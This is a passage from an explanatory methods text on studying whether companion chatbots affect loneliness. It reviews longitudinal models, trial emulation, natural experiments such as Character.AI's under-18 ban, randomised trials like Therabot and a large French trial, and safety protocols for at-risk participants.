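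A third factor could also produce the whole figure. If depression correlates at 0.41 with chatbot engagement and at −0.41 with time spent with others, then engagement and time with others will correlate at 0.41 × −0.41, or about −0.17, even if neither affects the other. The researchers adjusted this path for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but not for earlier wellbeing or contact with others. Someone who became withdrawn before the first survey and then turned to Character.AI would count as evidence of displacement.

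The researchers checked whether the timing of the engagement measure affected its link with wellbeing. They simulated engagement at points between the two surveys by blending people's earlier and later scores. The association stayed negative throughout, but weakened as they gave the earlier score more weight. This pattern could reflect a short-lived effect of chatbot use or a recent change in people's lives that affected both use and wellbeing.

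Surveying the same people at least three times about their chatbot engagement, human contact and wellbeing would give a better test of displacement. Researchers could check whether engagement in the first survey predicts a change in contact by the second, and whether that change predicts wellbeing in the third. A job loss between surveys could still affect engagement, contact and wellbeing.

Because Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up AI, they could attribute the average change in human contact to the pause, but they could not establish whether that change affected loneliness. Participants chose how to use their free time, and those who saw more friends may have felt less lonely for other reasons, so the team presented its mediation analysis as exploratory. To test whether more human contact reduces loneliness, researchers would have to assign that contact at random too,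 for example by arranging weekly calls for a random half of the users.

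## Following users over months and years

Researchers can't assign people to talk to a chatbot every night for three years, just as epidemiologists can't randomly assign people to be lonely. Epidemiologists who study loneliness instead follow people over time, and have developed several methods for working out which change came first and what else might explain the link between them. Researchers can use the same methods to study the effects of chatbots.

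### Comparing people with themselves

A *between-person* comparison tests whether people who use chatbots more are lonelier than people who use them less. A *within-person* comparison tests whether a person is lonelier than usual when they use a chatbot more than usual. The two can give opposite results, as they do for these four invented people. Use is measured in hours per week and loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale.

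| | January use | January loneliness | June use | June loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 32 | 3 | 28 |
| Tom | 7 | 38 | 5 | 42 |
| Ruth | 9 | 52 | 11 | 48 |
| Samir | 15 | 58 | 13 | 62 |

Ines averages 2 hours of chatbot use and 30 points of loneliness, while Samir averages 14 hours and 60 points. Across the four people's averages, each extra hour is associated with 2.5 more points of loneliness. Yet each person was 4 points less lonely in the month when they used the chatbot for two more hours, a drop of 2 points per hour. Analyzing all eight pairs of numbers together, without accounting for who supplied them, would give a rise of 2.3 points per hour.

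The within-person comparison removes everything that stays constant about a person, such as temperament or a long-standing illness, even if nobody measured it. In *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026) surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times at six-month intervals and found that lasting differences between people accounted for about 77% of the variation in loneliness scores.

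Factors that change over time can still bias the estimate. Losing a job, for example, could make someone lonelier and leave them more time for a chatbot. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because Ines may have had more to talk about in a good month. Someone whose use never varies adds nothing to a within-person estimate.

### Which came first

To test for reverse causation, researchers can use a *cross-lagged model*, which predicts each person's score in one round of questions (a *wave*) from their scores in the wave before:

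- loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use
- use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is positive, heavier users became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people increased their use, which is reverse causation. Both can be positive at once.

Stable differences between people can create a false result in this model. Suppose that chatbot use and loneliness have no effect on each other. Three quarters of the variation in each comes from stable differences, and people's stable levels of the two correlate at 0.4. Loneliness scores from different waves will then correlate at 0.75, and use will correlate with loneliness at 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30, whichever waves the scores come from. The model will estimate:

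b = (0.30 − 0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) = 0.08

This happens because one questionnaire measures a person's usual loneliness imperfectly, and their chatbot use gives further information about it. Marttila and colleagues cite guidelines under which 0.07 is a medium effect in models of this kind, so an effect that does not exist would be classed as medium.

The *random-intercept* form of the model avoids this error by separating each score into the person's usual level and their deviation from it. If Owen usually scores 50 and scores 56 this spring, the model uses only the 6 points. It then tests whether unusually high use in one quarter is followed by unusually high loneliness in the next. In the example above, b would be zero. This form needs at least three waves, so it could not be used for the two-wave Character.AI cohort. It does not remove the effect of events such as a job loss.

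### How long to wait between waves

Marttila and colleagues used a related model that also allows effects within a single wave. When people's problematic internet use was 1 SD higher, their loneliness in the same wave was 0.14 SD higher, and the estimate in the other direction was 0.12. But neither predicted the other after six or twelve months.

Six months between waves may have been too long to detect an effect. The researchers cite two methodologists' example of aspirin, which does nothing within minutes, a lot after a few hours and little the next day, so a study that measures pain at the wrong time will miss its effect. If a 0.12 SD rise in loneliness halves every month, it will be less than 0.01 SD after four months. An effect that builds up and fades between two waves may appear only as an association between measures taken in the same wave, which makes its direction hard to establish.

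The right interval between measurements depends on how quickly the suspected effect appears and fades, so a cohort study needs daily prompts in selected weeks as well as questionnaires every three months.

The Finnish results are also relevant to the idea of a vicious circle. Marttila and colleagues calculated that if someone's problematic use stayed 1 SD above normal, their loneliness would rise to about 0.15 SD above its usual level and then stop.

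### A year of social chatbot use in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, psychologists Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys. Half lived in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40.

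In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, which included advice on life decisions as well as companionship and regular social conversation. One question measured how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt, and a broader measure covered social connection. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each wave, and average use did not change significantly over the year.

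People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and increased use predicted greater emotional isolation at the next survey. On a broader measure of connection, feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk said the effects were small and similar in size in both directions. He advised against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn also caution against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

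In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the split result to the stability of social connection. She expects chatbot use to change how isolated people feel before it changes their whole self-image. That is plausible, but the result on the single question may also be due to chance, which is more likely when researchers explore several outcomes. A significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another do not show that the effects differ. The evidence that lonelier people turn to chatbots is stronger because it appeared on both measures.

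The surveys also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. These events did not predict an increase in chatbot use, which makes them a less likely explanation for the link. But a list of events would not capture a slowly worsening depression. The study also does not show what happens to severely lonely people, which Dunn calls an urgent question.

### Imitating a trial

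Cross-lagged models describe how two scores move together over time. To estimate what happens when someone starts using a chatbot for company, researchers can write the protocol of the trial they would like to run and then follow it as closely as possible with observational data. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) contrasts this with the common practice of starting from an available database and comparing exposed with unexposed people. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists the parts of such a protocol, which here could look like this:

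| Part | Ideal trial | Imitation in a cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | No chatbot use for company in the past year | The same, checked at every wave |
| Options compared | Start weekly use for company, or don't | The same |
| Assignment | By chance | By the person's own choice, with matching on earlier loneliness, mood, contacts, sleep and life events |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Week when use began, or the same calendar week for the matched non-starter |
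| Length of follow-up | 12 months | 12 months, including people who soon stop |
| Outcome | Loneliness at 12 months | The same |
| Analysis | Everyone in the group they were assigned to | Everyone in the group they were in at the start |

Following people from the time they start using an AI companion prevents the common error of leaving out those who stop. Suppose 100 people start using one. Loneliness falls by an average of 3 points in the 60 who continue and rises by an average of 5 points in the 40 who stop. Average loneliness across all 100 rises by 0.2 points, but a study that recruited only current users would find a 3-point fall.

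In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users with posts by 5,657 people from forums about Alexa and Google Assistant and 6,770 general Reddit users. They matched people on earlier posting, vocabulary and signs of distress, then measured how each group's language changed from the year before a start date to the year after it. This method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change.

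Language expressing loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more among Replika users than in either comparison group. Other results depended on the comparison group, which a study with only one such group could not have shown. For example, Replika users' posting frequency rose relative to the Alexa and Google Assistant group but fell relative to general Reddit users.

The main weakness is the start date, which was the person's first post or comment in a Replika forum and could have come long after they installed the app. Some people may have first posted because they were already upset, perhaps about the removal of roleplay in February 2023. The researchers also selected users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", which favours attached users. And someone who joins a forum where people discuss loneliness may write about it more without feeling any lonelier.

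Imitating a trial does not solve problems in the data. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) lists unmeasured confounding, poor measurement and incomplete follow-up as examples. According to the paper, researchers also often adjust the protocol after looking at the data, which makes the usual margins of error too narrow. It proposes settling the protocol using one part of the sample and estimating the effect using another.

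### When a company cuts off access

Like the Replika update, a sudden loss of access is a natural experiment that avoids some self-selection problems. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit under-18s to two hours a day and then reduce the limit. The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the ban took effect on that date.

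Comparing teenagers before and after the ban would mix the ban's effect with the effects of exams and the Christmas holidays. Users aged 18 and 19 who kept access are a better comparison, but their yearly schedules differ from those of younger teenagers, so researchers also need non-users from both age groups. The loneliness scores below are invented.

| Group | October | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
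| Users aged 16–17, who lost access | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| Users aged 18–19, who kept access | 45 | 48 | +3 |
| Non-users aged 16–17 | 38 | 37 | −1 |
| Non-users aged 18–19 | 38 | 39 | +1 |

Among users, loneliness rose by 2 points less in the younger group, which lost access, than in the older group. The same 2-point gap appears among non-users, whom the ban did not affect, so subtracting one gap from the other gives an estimated effect of zero. This assumes that, without the ban, the two age groups would have diverged equally among users and non-users. Several earlier waves of data would help researchers check that assumption.

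A study of Character.AI's ban on young users has to take its first measurement before the announcement, since teenagers may have changed their habits or begun to worry as soon as they heard. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the company publicised the ban widely and gave young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. A Berkeley bioethicist in the same report worried that some children might harm themselves when they lost access. A survey in January could miss a crisis in the first week, so researchers should also contact participants within days of the ban taking effect.

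Some teenagers probably kept their access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement of age limits as weak and signing up with a false age as easy. Researchers should still group people by their real age, because those who evade a ban may differ from those who accept it. If only 60% of under-18s lost access and the group's average loneliness changed by 0.6 points, the effect on those who lost it would be 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 1 point, provided the ban had no effect on the others. Researchers also need records of other app use, since a teenager who moves to ChatGPT is still using a chatbot.

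Some events affect every user of an app, so a comparison group has to come from elsewhere. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study of 58 users around the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app, for which the comparison group would have to come from similar apps that stayed open. In all these cases, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, researchers estimate the effect of stopping use, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Unlike users who lose a companion, the trial's participants had volunteered and knew that their access would return.

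### People who leave the study

Some participants drop out of long studies, and they may differ from those who stay. Someone may stop answering because they are depressed, or because they have recovered and lost interest. In the one-year follow-up on motives, people with a mental health condition were more likely to drop out. But in the Character.AI cohort, Zhang and colleagues found that people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Researchers therefore can't assume that dropout biases results in a particular direction.

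Much of the dropout happens early. Marttila and colleagues began with 1,530 people, of whom 78% answered the second survey and 58% answered the sixth. Only 753 people (49%) answered all six. Folk and Dunn had complete data from 979 people, or 46% of their participants.

Weighting can correct for dropout as well as oversampling, by having people who stay represent similar people who leave. Suppose a study follows 1,000 chatbot users, of whom 400 are severely lonely at the start. A year later, 160 of the lonely users and 480 of the other 600 respond to the follow-up. In each group, 48 respondents are dependent on the chatbot.

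- Without weights, 96 of 640 people are dependent, or 15%.
- With weights, each lonely respondent counts as 2.5 people (400 ÷ 160) and each of the others as 1.25 (600 ÷ 480). The estimate is (48 × 2.5 + 48 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000, or 18%.
- In the best case, none of the 360 missing people is dependent, and the figure is 96 ÷ 1,000, or about 10%.
- In the worst case, all of them are, and it is 456 ÷ 1,000, or about 46%.

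Weighting assumes that lonely people who left are as likely to be dependent as lonely people who stayed. If people left because their chatbot use had taken over their lives, the 18% estimate is too low. The best and worst cases don't require this assumption, but they give a range too wide to be of much use. A compromise is to assume that the missing people in each group are between half and twice as likely to be dependent as those who answered, which gives a range of 14% to 26%.

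The gap between the best and worst cases always equals the proportion missing, here 36 percentage points. When a study compares two groups, their gaps add up, so with 10% missing from each, the difference between users and non-users is uncertain by 20 points before any sampling error. Preventing dropout therefore helps more than any later correction. One efficient method is to choose a random tenth of the people who stop answering and try hard to reach them by phone or letter. Their answers can then represent the rest of the missing group.

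### A cohort that could answer the question

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 6,000 people aged 16 or over, users and non-users, sampled at random with extra severely lonely people |
| Length | Two years in which people may start using a chatbot for company, then a third year so that everyone who starts has 12 months of follow-up |
| Questionnaires | Every three months, with daily prompts for one week a year and for a week soon after someone starts |
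| Chatbot use | Device records where possible, chat histories from a subgroup, and purpose at every wave |
| Other changes | Dates of moves, job losses, bereavements, break-ups, illness, and changes in treatment or working hours |
| Outcomes | Loneliness, contact with people and dependence, with permission to link health records |
| Sudden changes | A short survey ready to send to affected and unaffected users within two days of an announcement |
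| Dropout | At least 80% still answering a year after starting use, several ways to reach each person, and no reliance on one survey platform |
| Analysis | A published plan for a within-person model and an imitated trial |

In the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, about two thirds of adults had not used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. A similar cohort of 6,000 would include about 4,000 such people. If 2% of those who have not yet started begin weekly use each quarter, which is only a guess, about 600 will have started after two years. If a fifth of them drop out of the study, 480 will remain, whom researchers could match with 2,400 people who did not start.

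For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Adjusting for earlier loneliness, which correlates at about 0.75 with later loneliness, reduces the unexplained spread to √(1 − 0.75²), or 0.66 SD. The smallest effect the cohort could reliably detect is then:

2.8 × 0.66 × √(1/480 + 1/2,400) = 0.09 SD

That is about 0.9 points on the 20-item UCLA scale. But if only 100 of the 600 starters were severely lonely, the study could reliably detect an effect in that group only if it were at least about 0.23 SD. With 300, the threshold would fall to 0.13 SD, so researchers should choose how many severely lonely people to recruit based on the size of effect they need to detect in that group.

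## Trials that assign people to a chatbot or to something else

Even a cohort study of 6,000 people can't rule out that something the researchers never measured led some of them to start using a chatbot. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Its findings depend on what the other group does, so researchers need to choose that comparison first.

How helpful a chatbot looks in a trial depends on what it is compared with. If loneliness fell by 3 points over four weeks among people who got a chatbot, the chatbot would look better than a waiting list where loneliness fell by 1 point, no better than keeping a journal if that also lowered it by 3, and worse than texting a stranger if that lowered it by 5.

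| The other group | What a difference between the groups shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the same chatbot | The effect of getting it now instead of later | People who are waiting may put off seeking other help |
| Carries on as usual | The effect of adding the chatbot to ordinary life | Routine, attention and expectation all count as effects of the chatbot |
| Plays a game | The effect of conversation, beyond a daily activity on a screen | The game may affect mood too |
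| Keeps a journal | The effect of getting replies, beyond putting feelings into words | Journaling may itself help, which hides a benefit |
| Talks to another person | Whether the chatbot does as well as human contact | The answer depends on who the other person is |
| Gets an established treatment | Whether the chatbot could stand in for that treatment | Researchers must decide in advance how much worse would still be acceptable |

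### Carrying on as usual

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. The decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people who join a programme when they are unusually lonely tend to improve anyway.

The largest trial so far points the other way. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their French participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part, and those in the chatbot group found the conversations pleasant. But compared with the other group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also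 ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

A trial this large can detect differences of 0.05 or 0.06 SD, so a result can be statistically clear and still too small for most people to notice. The analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), predicted that the conversations might either help people work through their concerns or encourage them to dwell on their problems. But people who wrote about their troubles in a notebook every evening might dwell on them too, so the trial can't show whether the harm came from the chatbot's replies or from the daily attention to personal problems. A third group that kept a journal would have separated these two explanations.

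The product and the users probably matter too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week trial in which students given a chatbot designed to improve wellbeing became less lonely than students given nothing.

### A word game

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both tasks involve typing alone in an app that rewards people for coming back, so the comparison separates the effect of talking with a companion from the effect of a new daily routine. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

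Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the Replika and games groups, but the analysis covered only the 155 people who finished (78 and 77, respectively). Without adjustment for earlier scores, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. The result makes a large effect unlikely but is compatible with a small benefit or a small harm like the one in France.

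On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, but the difference was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. It could also mean that people wanted more company or support than the chatbot gave them.

The trial was a weak test of whether vulnerable people respond differently. The researchers used loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures to divide the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The two subgroups gave similar answers about how much the chatbot had affected their relationships, but these self-reports were unreliable. People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on the social health scale were no better. A more informative test would compare the measured loneliness of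 vulnerable people who got Replika with that of vulnerable people who got word games.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62% from the games group who had kept playing. Three weeks of assigned use evidently didn't make most people dependent on Replika, but people who seek out a companion themselves may be more susceptible.

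### A fellow student or a journal

The University of British Columbia trial that found a chatbot did no better than a journal also compared the chatbot with a human texting partner. UBC Psychology reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day about their lives. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Between the start of the trial and day 15, loneliness fell only among students who texted another person. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but this benefit did not build up over time.

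According to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026), the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Both kinds of conversation averaged eight to ten messages a day. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

The human partners had other advantages. Each pair met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and a third of the students in the human group later exchanged contact details. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. A university deciding whether to pair up its students or give them a chatbot can largely ignore these differences, but they make it hard to tell whether a message from a person does more good than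 the same message from a machine.

Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks that companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. Human pairs also complicate the statistics. If two partners' loneliness scores correlate at 0.2 because they shared conversations, 100 people in pairs provide about as much information as 83 people studied separately.

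*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a *crossover* design, in which everyone tries both conditions in random order. Students in Singapore spent five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday either chatting with ChatGPT as a friend or writing a journal, then swapped after a weekend's break. The design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. However, it suits only effects that fade quickly, and is a poor way to study dependence or lasting loneliness, because any effect that lasts longer than the weekend will distort the second week's results.

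The students reported higher self-esteem after journaling than after chatting. Nobody measured self-esteem beforehand, so journaling may have raised it or the chatbot may have lowered it. Self-esteem was also one of ten exploratory measures of wellbeing. If the conditions had the same effect on all ten, and the measures were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant difference. The analysis included only 52 of the 86 students who signed up, and 15 of the others were excluded for failing to follow the instructions or submit proof.

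### A therapy chatbot for patients

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver psychotherapy. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for another four, and 104 to a waiting list.

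National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall after 4 weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average fall after 8 weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot users. That figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway, since people on the waiting list improved by about half as much as the Therabot group over eight weeks. The 3.5-point difference between the groups at four weeks is the better estimate of Therabot's effect.

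The effect is still substantial. If the changes followed a bell curve with the spread that National Elf Service reports, about 57% of the Therabot group would have improved by at least 5 points, the usual threshold for a change that matters, compared with 35% of the waiting-list group. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 SD at four weeks.

Comparison with a waiting list can't show how much of this came from the therapy in Therabot's replies, because patients knew which group they were in, and those with Therabot also got daily prompts and a reason to hope. Comparing Therabot with a human therapist would require another trial. Users rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients in earlier research rated theirs with a therapist, but these were different patients in different studies.

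The results also do not show that ChatGPT or Replika would help such patients. Therabot's developers spent more than 100,000 hours on it and trained it on mental health dialogues that experts had selected. Staff checked every reply after it was sent, and they intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Someone who opens a general assistant has no staff checking its replies, no diagnosis on file and no planned course of treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the investigators' warning that developers had not trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots for treating clinical symptoms.

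The French participants, who mostly had general-purpose tools to choose from, became more depressed on average. The two trials used different participants, comparison groups and chatbots, so comparing them can't show which kind of chatbot is better. A direct test would assign similar patients to a therapy chatbot, a general assistant or a waiting list, with the same reminders and safety checks in every group. Researchers would need to repeat it as the models change, because results from a 2024 general assistant are weak evidence about one released in late 2026.

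### How many people a trial needs

As in the cohort calculation, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error for an 80% chance of detecting it. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) SD. For an effect of *d* SD, this gives:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

A trial needs about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers must recruit more than that to make up for people who drop out and for people who never use the chatbot they were assigned, since non-users dilute the average effect.

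| True effect of use | People per group | With 20% dropout | With 20% dropout and 20% who never use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,960 | 3,060 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 490 | 770 |
| 0.3 SD | 170 | 220 | 340 |

Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start can reduce the number of people a trial needs. If starting and later loneliness scores correlate at 0.75, as assumed for the cohort above, a trial needs 44% as many people, or about 690 per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

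Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the effect on lonely people and the effect on others takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.1 SD, even if half the sample is lonely. That would be about 6,300 per group before any adjustment. None of these sample sizes would be enough for crisis outcomes, which are far rarer.

### When people ignore their assignment

Some people assigned to a chatbot will hardly use it. In the Therabot group, the number of messages ranged from 1 to 1,557. Excluding the people who sent one message would bias the result, as excluding people who stop does in a cohort. *Intention-to-treat analysis* avoids this by comparing everyone in their randomly assigned groups, whatever they did afterwards. Fréget and colleagues chose it in advance as their main analysis. It estimates the effect of offering or recommending a chatbot, which is often what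 a health service needs to know.

Comparing heavy with light users inside the chatbot group would bring self-selection back, because people decide for themselves how much to talk to it.

People in the comparison group may also use chatbots. In the French trial, they could keep their usual habits, and both groups privately noted the days on which they discussed personal matters with AI. If 70% of the chatbot group and 30% of the comparison group do so daily, the assignment has changed the behaviour of only 40% of people. A true effect of 0.2 SD would then appear as a difference of 0.08 SD, and the trial would need 2,450 people per group instead of 390. As chatbots become more common, comparison groups that don't use them will be harder to find.

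### What participants expect

A drug trial can give the comparison group an identical dummy pill, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. If they expect it to help, they may feel better or report that they do. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* raises this problem with a trial in which students probably knew that Replika was the treatment being tested.

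Researchers can reduce the effect of participants' expectations by comparing the chatbot with another activity that they find equally promising. Researchers can also describe the study neutrally, as one about daily habits, and ask everyone after assignment but before the first session how much benefit they expect. If the chatbot group expects much more benefit, a small improvement in its scores is hard to interpret. Expectations affect counts of calls and meetings less than they affect feelings, so the extra dinners alone in the French trial are more persuasive than the loneliness scores by themselves.

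### Paying people to stop

To study what years of use have done to people who already rely on chatbots, researchers can pay existing users to stop, because assigning chatbots to new users doesn't show these effects. They developed this method for social media. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025) describes a trial by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues. Roya News' *36,000 people take part in study on social media break experiment* (2026) reports that about 36,000 people took part and that breaks of up to six weeks from Facebook or Instagram improved emotional wellbeing.

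Individual results can differ widely from the average. In The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), the psychiatrist John Torous calls a smaller study's average results encouraging but describes the variation between people as "tremendous".

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to AI in the trial described earlier. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. Everyone had therefore signed up to abstain, which reduces differences in expectations and dropout between the groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

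Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more than one day without it, with a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% had complied fully.

The loneliness result needs confirmation from a larger trial. The researchers designed this one to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, although repeated measurements made the estimate more precise than that plan implies. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and in the worst case that imbalance could shift the result by about 0.25 SD. The estimates were similar when the researchers corrected for dropout, but such corrections can't account for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. People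 in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others.

This trial's results apply mainly to people who use ChatGPT for practical tasks. About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent use, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The payment rule excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out many of the most dependent users. Future trials could ask everyone for the lowest payment they would accept, as the French researchers planned to do, and offer larger sums to a random few of those who refuse.

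Larger payments make the ethical problem worse. Owen, the night worker, confides in his chatbot for three hours at a time and is short of money. He might take $80 to give up his main source of support, then keep quiet about a bad night because asking the chatbot for help would cost him the bonus. Users were distressed when companies altered their companions, which suggests that some people would suffer during a break even if it eventually helped them.

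Excluding everyone like Owen would make the trial safer, but it would then miss the people for whom the answer matters most. There are several ways to include them at lower risk:

- **Reduce use instead of ending it.** A cap of 30 minutes a day leaves the chatbot available in a bad moment.
- **Let people override the block.** University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study with one phase in which participants can bypass the block and another in which they can't. Overrides would also help to measure dependence, since each one records a moment when someone failed to keep to their own plan.
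- **Provide human contact in both groups.** If everyone gets a weekly call from the same trained person, nobody loses all support, and the calls can't explain a difference between the groups. The results would then apply only to people who receive such calls.
- **Protect the payment.** Participants should keep their money if they return to the chatbot because they are in distress. They should also keep their companion's settings and past conversations.

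Researchers should begin with users who have at least one person to confide in, and extend the trial to more isolated users only if the early results are reassuring.

### High-risk participants and a safety protocol

Trials of digital tools often exclude people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. This protects them from an untested product, but the absence of serious harm in such a trial may then be weak evidence that the product is safe for the people most likely to be harmed.

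Admitting high-risk people to a trial isn't enough, because effects on a small group may still not show up in the average. Suppose that 5% of users are at high risk and a chatbot makes them 0.5 SD lonelier, while everyone else becomes 0.05 SD less lonely. The average user would be about 0.02 SD less lonely, so the chatbot would look harmless. Researchers therefore need to recruit enough high-risk people, usually through clinics that can look after them, and report their results separately.

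Every trial also needs a plan for participants who become suicidal, including those who seemed well at the start. The Therabot staff read the conversations, but the French researchers never had access to their participants' conversations and so could not have noticed a suicidal message. A team that doesn't read messages has to rely on questionnaires and on participants asking for help, and must tell participants this. Safeguards in the chatbot can help, but according to Dartmouth, the Therabot researchers warn that without clinician oversight such systems can become dangerous to someone in a crisis.

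A workable protocol could look like this:

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Asks about suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and records each person's location, phone number and emergency contact |
| Every questionnaire | Shows crisis numbers, and checks answers about suicide on the day they arrive |
| Possible risk | A trained person rings the same day to ask about intent, plans and access to means |
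| Immediate danger | A clinician stays on the line while a colleague calls emergency services |
| Afterwards | A clinician decides with the participant whether to stop or restore the chatbot, and arranges further care |
| Throughout | An independent committee compares crises in the two groups and can stop the trial |

People whose assignment changes for safety reasons should stay in the study if they are willing. Intention-to-treat analysis analyzes them as part of their original group. If the team removed them, the chatbot group could lose the people the chatbot had harmed.

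The team has to budget for this work. In a trial of 2,000 people, if 8% report any thoughts of death or self-harm on the first questionnaire, 160 people will need a response that day. Automatic follow-up questions might show that a fifth of them, 32 people, need a call. At 45 minutes each, including notes, the calls would take 24 hours of trained staff time, so the team should spread enrolment over several weeks.

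## Trials that vary how the chatbot behaves

A developer with millions of users usually has to decide how to change its chatbot rather than whether to offer one, such as whether the next version should speak aloud, remember last week's conversation or reply more warmly. Trials that compare a chatbot with a journal or a waiting list give little help with these decisions because they test all of the chatbot's features at once. If a companion chatbot made people lonelier than a journal did, its developer still wouldn't know whether to change its tone, memory or voice.

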